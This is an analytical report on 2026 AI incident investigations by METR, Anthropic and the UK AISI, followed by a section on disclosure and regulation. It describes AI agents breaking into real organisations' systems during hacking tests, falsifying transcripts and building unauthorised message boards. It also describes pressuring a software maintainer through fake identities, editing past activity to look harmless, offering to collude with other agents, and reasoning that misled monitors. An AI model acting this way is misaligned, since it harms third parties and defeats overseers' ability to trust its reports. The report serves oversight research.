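These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents matches a simple text search, and OpenAI's technical staff could confirm many of the dates. The number of attackers and the breakdown of their motives depended on AI judgment, and METR did not have time to inspect closely how the motives were classified. The least secure finding is that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, because it depends on unreliable tools having missed nothing important. Chan said bluntly that such tools are unreliable, but METR also wrote that it could not have done a similar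 investigation in the time available without them.

### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work for its report, but they did not see the report in advance or check its claims.

OpenAI and METR put different weight on the agents' motives. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also acknowledged that agents kept going because they were worried about the scorer, which METR considered the more important motive. The motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked. The difference matters because stolen answers spoil one test, but an agent that learns to fool its examiners could also undermine others, including those meant to show whether a model is safe.

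OpenAI and METR disagree more sharply about the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that METR found. Neither report settles the question, and OpenAI should explain the difference because anyone investigating the next incident will need to know which records to trust.

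OpenAI also described the attack as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept given its own timeline. Agents had built message boards during training in May, were using one in June, and built another in July within about a day of restarting. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Impossible tasks and reduced safeguards may have made the July attack unusually severe, but the underlying behaviour was too common to call an outlier. METR might have said more about this if its scope had included the wider pattern.

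OpenAI's report revealed more about the company's own failures than the outside report did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with warning signs OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, all of which OpenAI had disclosed itself. It also reported that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. A company bent on protecting its image would have left much of this out. But outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had disclosed everything, or test its claim that the instructions and software used in its public products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

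METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows how voluntary access can influence a report even when the company makes no threats.

### Access, time or volume

The gaps in the investigation had different causes.

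| What remained unsettled | Main cause |
|---|---|
| How training produced the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Why OpenAI did not act on earlier warnings | Outside the agreed scope |
| What the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July | Outside the agreed dates |
| Whether the research model would behave this way again | OpenAI had locked the model away, and the question was outside the scope |
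| Whether AI reviewers missed subtle deception or misread motives | Volume of records |
| How some of the agents' experiments ended | Too little time |

The investigators had no access to the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the test with one condition changed, which would have been the best way to find out what caused the attack. The investigators also could not look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data, which is a more ordinary restriction. They could request more records, but they had to know what to ask for and rely on OpenAI to retrieve it.

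The investigators left much of the analysis from several of their searches unread and made some discoveries too late to follow up. More time would have helped with both problems, but no small team could read all the transcripts, and extra weeks would have made the AI reviewers only somewhat easier to check.

METR's findings were therefore in doubt mainly because there was so much material to review. It could not answer the larger questions about OpenAI mainly because the scope of its investigation was restricted. Some of those questions did not require reading millions of tokens. For example, an outside evaluator with standing access in June could have asked why the test was still running after responders had traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board.

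## Anthropic's test incidents and the revised account of their cause

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. A week later it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and blamed the test set-up more than the models. By early September it had found a fourth case and concluded that its first explanation had blamed the models too little.

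### The search and the four cases

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the first day and identified the three cases on the second. All three happened in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that helps Anthropic measure how well its models can hack. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden flag, much as in the test OpenAI's agents were taking.

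Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration that Anthropic said neither company had noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models had gone through their normal safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cited an unnamed source with a slightly different account, in which the environment had internet access for realism and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. OpenAI disclosed a very similar case in early August, also from a test with Irregular.

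By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The public might never have heard of these cases if Anthropic had not gone looking for them.

The July search was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the fourth case, in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

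| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a real company's user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
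| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |

The Opus 4.6 case, from January, is the oldest and in one respect the least worrying. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command for giving up from working. The model tried seven more times during the run.

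### The July explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and two of the three had repeatedly written that the real systems they found were simulated. The exercise also required them to attack systems. On this reading, the models had acted on false information people had given them. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

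Some facts in the same announcement fitted this explanation badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's behaviour was not ideal, but after a week's work it still largely accepted the models' own accounts.

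By the end of August, Anthropic had begun to revise its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In early September, Anthropic published a full alignment assessment that confirmed both alignment failures, though it called the first "biased reasoning". Anthropic also withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, writing that it should not have based this "solely on what Claude said it believed".

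### Why the models' reasoning was weak evidence

A model's written reasoning often helps to explain what it does next, but it is not a direct record of the process that produces the action. Models leave things out, and whatever drives a model to finish its task may also drive it to write reasons for carrying on. A model might write "this is a simulation" because the set-up had fooled it or because that reading allowed it to continue, and the sentence fits both explanations equally well.

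*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the summer's incidents, separates evidence that an agent did something from evidence of why it did so. In the study, an agent "believed" something only in the sense that its written reasoning contained the statement.

Anthropic's researchers looked for tests that would distinguish between the two explanations. They first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs but almost never did while pursuing its task.

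The researchers then restarted the run from saved points with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because the set-up fooled it, stronger signs that the target was real should have made it stop. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, such signs raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of reruns.

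Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic called the effect small, but the answers should not have changed if Mythos 5 sincerely held its belief about the internet.

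The reruns also cast doubt on July's most encouraging case. When restarted from the moment it recognised a real company, the internal research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. But when the instructions let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, soon after its target disappeared. This suggests test designers could prevent some of this behaviour with little effort.

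By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it accessed the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading.

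The September assessment has its own weaknesses. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the output and could not check all of it by hand. Simulated reruns may also differ from the original situation. Researchers tried to read Mythos 5's internal activity directly and found hints of unstated doubt, but the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats those results as inconclusive. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers most because researchers have the most experience with them, even though they misled it in July. The conclusion that the reasoning was biased is still well supported because it rests mainly on comparisons between conditions. It is still unclear whether the model in any sense knew better.

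Biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as having no real consequences. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. METR's AI reviewers had shown a similar weakness at OpenAI. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, though, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

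### Anthropic's correction and METR's review

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. It overturned a flattering explanation within six weeks, said plainly why it had been wrong, and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It also disclosed an embarrassing choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had been trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version trained without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. No outsider could have discovered this without access to the company's training records.

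The episode still shows why a company's first account of its own incident needs checking. Anthropic was under pressure to publish quickly, and it gave the explanation that reflected best on its product. The announcement already contained evidence against that explanation. Anthropic also found the fourth case while preparing files for METR, so the prospect of an outside review improved the record before the review began.

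Anthropic was in talks with METR in July and had signed an agreement by the time it published the September assessment. The agreement allows METR to examine all four incidents, including transcripts from outside the periods in which they occurred, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, which would have ended around the start of November, and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR had apparently not published its findings when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own investigation of Mythos 5 in November. AISI cited METR's work on OpenAI's agents but nothing by METR on Anthropic's incidents.

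### The UK incident

AISI had started from an incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, while Anthropic was reviewing its records, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

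Like Anthropic, AISI had switched off the developers' filters. But it had opened the internet connection on purpose, so the misunderstanding that Anthropic blamed in July could not explain this incident. AISI's choices contributed to the incident. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, it did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and its faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

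AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been a few days earlier, writing that it could not yet be certain how far the agents had thought they were in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

Anthropic's September assessment was accurate about the four cases it covered, but it gave an incomplete picture of the model because it left the UK incident for a later analysis. Anthropic reported that in those cases Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. In the UK incident, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, and one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task.

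### The November investigation

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation, which six AISI researchers carried out. They used unredacted transcripts, could read the full reasoning of every model they tested, and ran the models with the hacking filters off. They shared and discussed findings with Anthropic, where a small group could also see the unredacted transcripts. They were independent of Anthropic but had a stake of their own, because AISI had designed the test that went wrong.

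Their first experiment started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers removed misleading wording from this summary and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each model 225 times.

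With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, if asked, that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

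Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use such files. Another was the circular argument that because the exercise must have a solution, the person the model had decided to attack must be part of it. All 15 favoured continuing. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, which agrees with Anthropic's September assessment.

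The second experiment tested whether the UK incident was a one-off. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating each several times, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
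| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

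Anthropic's newer models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in a test, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become safer or better at noticing when someone is checking. In Anthropic's own re-creation of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The lower rates appear to support Anthropic's claim that it has improved, and the company thinks better training may be responsible. But the researchers found that the newer models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs.

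The investigation has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. It relies heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, and all the experiments were simulations. An Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the simulations and classified the results, so the outside investigators depended on the company's technology. Their agreement with Anthropic about Mythos 5 is still meaningful because they studied a different incident with their own experiments.

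They could not establish why Mythos 5 reasons this way. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish a task, but they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic, which has that information, found milder forms of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training but no single root cause. Anthropic's published description of METR's access covers transcripts, the models and conversations with staff, but does not mention training records.

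## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the evidence withheld from the public

METR saw internal figures on Anthropic's training that autumn while trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the report that METR published in November. About two weeks before that report came out, METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In both cases, METR based its judgment partly on evidence its readers could not see.

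### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable was an unreleased one that Anthropic called Model 2 and considered slightly better overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

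Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. In the worst case, where a model was misaligned in all settings and nobody knew, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

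Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic has released more capable models since July, and the older models' limits offer no protection against those.

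They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

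Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the August risk report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their view is plausible, since outsiders who attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found gaps the companies had missed, as METR's *Updates* record. But the public cannot tell how many examples there were or how serious they were.

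METR's review had no redactions, but it was less open than that suggests, because Anthropic had already left the examples out of its public risk report. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since describing a monitoring failure could help someone exploit it. But the public report made the monitoring look better than it was, and the public would not have known this without METR.

### How METR measured the acceleration

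The November assessment was much larger. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

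METR described the access as unprecedented. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes figures on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR also saw how much compute went to each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of the AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

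Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. It also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9.

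| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

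The main estimate implies that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or assumptions such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR changed the assumption about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

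METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 also makes its later progress look faster. Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, based on the benchmarks and other evidence, much of which the public cannot see.

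METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered this figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's additional help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

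In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and two fits Narayanan's argument that making individual tasks faster speeds up the whole process much less.

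According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. He wrote that METR found no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This is the most unfortunate of the known redactions, because Anthropic has better data than almost anyone on the bottlenecks that could prevent an intelligence explosion, and an outside economist who disagrees with METR about them cannot examine the evidence.

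### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed that threshold since its previous risk report.

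Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

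Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because it was consistent with the company's best guess. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was still some way off, while the company thought it might already have passed it. The vaguer wording does not seem to have protected any technical secret, since competitors could not have copied a method from a statement that the speed-up was close to two.

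### How the terms compare with those for four companies

METR had worked under different terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

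METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

These terms protected METR's editorial independence fairly well, but they did less to ensure that readers knew what was missing. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed other interesting details that supported its claims, and that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left because it disliked the findings.

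| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of acceleration | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided what METR saw | Anthropic, which supplied its internal risk report | Anthropic, which could decline METR's requests | Each company, which could also withdraw silently |
| Who decided what METR published | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, but did neither | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR controlled the report; each company controlled its own non-public information |
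| What METR disclosed about redactions | Anthropic had made none in the review | A description of every redaction important to its conclusions | Only redactions it considered highly relevant |
| What a reader can check | METR's reasoning against the public risk report | The trend in public models' benchmark scores | METR's tests of public models |
| What a reader cannot check | The examples of weak monitoring | Unreleased models' scores and most of the key evidence | The companies' private information |

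The formal terms were a poor guide to how much Anthropic removed. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues could make their main criticisms without revealing secrets. In November METR needed to discuss the data itself, so a general right to redact became far more important.

METR handled the November redactions better than those in May. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

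### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who fear an intelligence explosion should take this seriously. If METR had published details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, such as how it divides its compute, which experiments AI has made worthwhile and what still holds the company back, every other developer could have used them, including some with weaker safeguards. The report could then have sped up the AI progress it was intended to warn about, and Anthropic could not have taken the information back.

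The redactions may also have made the assessment possible. If Anthropic had expected METR to publish everything, it would probably have shown METR much less, and nobody outside the company would have known that the internal models supported a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, who explained the redactions to a committee of the British Parliament, also acknowledged this. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

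The same reason would justify withholding almost any useful fact about AI research. White described the missing information as both "highly commercially sensitive" and able to accelerate other developers. An outsider cannot separate the two concerns, because anything that helps a competitor catch up also reduces Anthropic's lead. The company had a lot of money at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The safety argument may still be sincere, but Anthropic would have wanted most of the same redactions if it had cared only about profit, so the redactions are not evidence of its motives either way.

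The argument is a good reason to keep research methods from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator, or to keep everyone from knowing what effect the hidden evidence had.

### Other ways to protect the same secrets

METR could publish the estimate it would have reached from public evidence alone next to the one it reached with all the evidence, without revealing any of the redacted material. Comparing the two would show whether the hidden evidence raised the estimate, lowered it or mainly made METR less certain. At present readers have to guess. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

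This would still leave readers dependent on METR, which admitted that they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR is in a reasonably good position to take on that responsibility, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and does not need Anthropic's money. But it needs Anthropic's cooperation, and it acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its wish to keep good relationships with companies had affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

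A second evaluator could therefore read the same evidence and say whether it agreed with METR. A few more people would then know Anthropic's secrets, a small risk for a company that had already given METR's team access. A second reading would be most useful for the evidence on bottlenecks, where two competent evaluators might well reach different conclusions. If they disagreed publicly, readers would learn something important even if neither evaluator could fully explain the disagreement.

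Someone should also check whether the redactions are necessary. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public would miss. In March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a later report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's May review of the February risk report also relied on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In November, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR's newer agreement lets it say whether a redaction was justified, and it could do so for research data if the agreement covered that data.

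Anthropic could also publish the evidence later. Research methods lose their commercial value quickly, particularly if open models stay only months behind the best closed ones. After a year's delay, the evidence would be nearly useless as a warning, but outsiders could still check how well METR had interpreted it and decide how far to trust METR's next report.

The best option for urgent decisions is to give the evidence to a public body in confidence. Officials could use it immediately, and competitors would not see it unless it leaked, which is a real risk. Politicians may also lack the technical knowledge to interpret training figures. A specialist body such as AISI, which already works with Anthropic, would be better able to interpret them and could then brief politicians.

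Anthropic's exchange with Parliament tests this option. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked on 27 November for the full report. White replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the report or the missing information. Byrne (2026) wrote back that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it did not justify withholding them from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country.

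White refused, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers. Confidential disclosure would largely address both concerns, so Anthropic would need another reason to refuse again, such as doubts about the committee's security. But Byrne's letter was only a request, which Anthropic could decline. Mowshowitz wants to take that decision away from the company, and has urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as Kelsey Piper had suggested.

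## Laws and inspections that could make access compulsory

A company can lawfully refuse a request like Byrne's, but not an inspector with a statutory right of entry. To remove the companies' control over access, a law would have to specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see, who pays them and who reads their findings. The rules that US states and the EU had adopted by late 2026 leave most of these choices to the companies, though Illinois and the EU require some outside review.

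### What existing rules require

| Rule | Status | What companies must report | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of risks from internal use every quarter; serious incidents within 15 days | No independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The same quarterly summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | No independent check |
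| Illinois's SB 315 | Adopted in 2026 | A public safety framework, including how the company uses outside assessors | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published 10 July 2025; the legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 | Risk management over a model's whole life; serious incidents | Independent evaluators test models |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that California and New York treat internal AI use almost identically. In both states, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". New York also requires large developers to register with the state, while California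 protects employees who report safety concerns.

Officials in both states receive summaries without the test results or incident logs behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check the summaries. A company could therefore comply by writing a sentence like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but left out how close the company thought it was to that factor.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to making access compulsory. It requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. But the company hires its own auditor, and a compliance audit mainly shows whether the company did what it said it would. Cotra complains that most safety commitments are too vague to prove or disprove, and a company with a vague framework would have little trouble passing such an audit.

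The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. An evaluator could do much of this testing through an external interface without learning what the company's own agents are allowed to do.

### Where internal AI use escapes the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps. One is that it is unclear when the rules apply. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company could use a model in its research for months before deciding that the use was extensive. The EU's AI Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use", but exempts those whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption, but the limits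 of the exemption are untested.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic about the wording of such laws. It reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public release. Regulators could therefore argue that the word includes internal use, but a company facing a large fine would argue for the narrower reading. Legislators could avoid the dispute by naming internal use in the law.

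Another gap is that a model can change quickly between assessments, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company can call each change minor. Quarterly summaries limit how long this can go on, but if AI progress were ten times as fast as today, one quarter would cover two and a half years of progress at the current pace.

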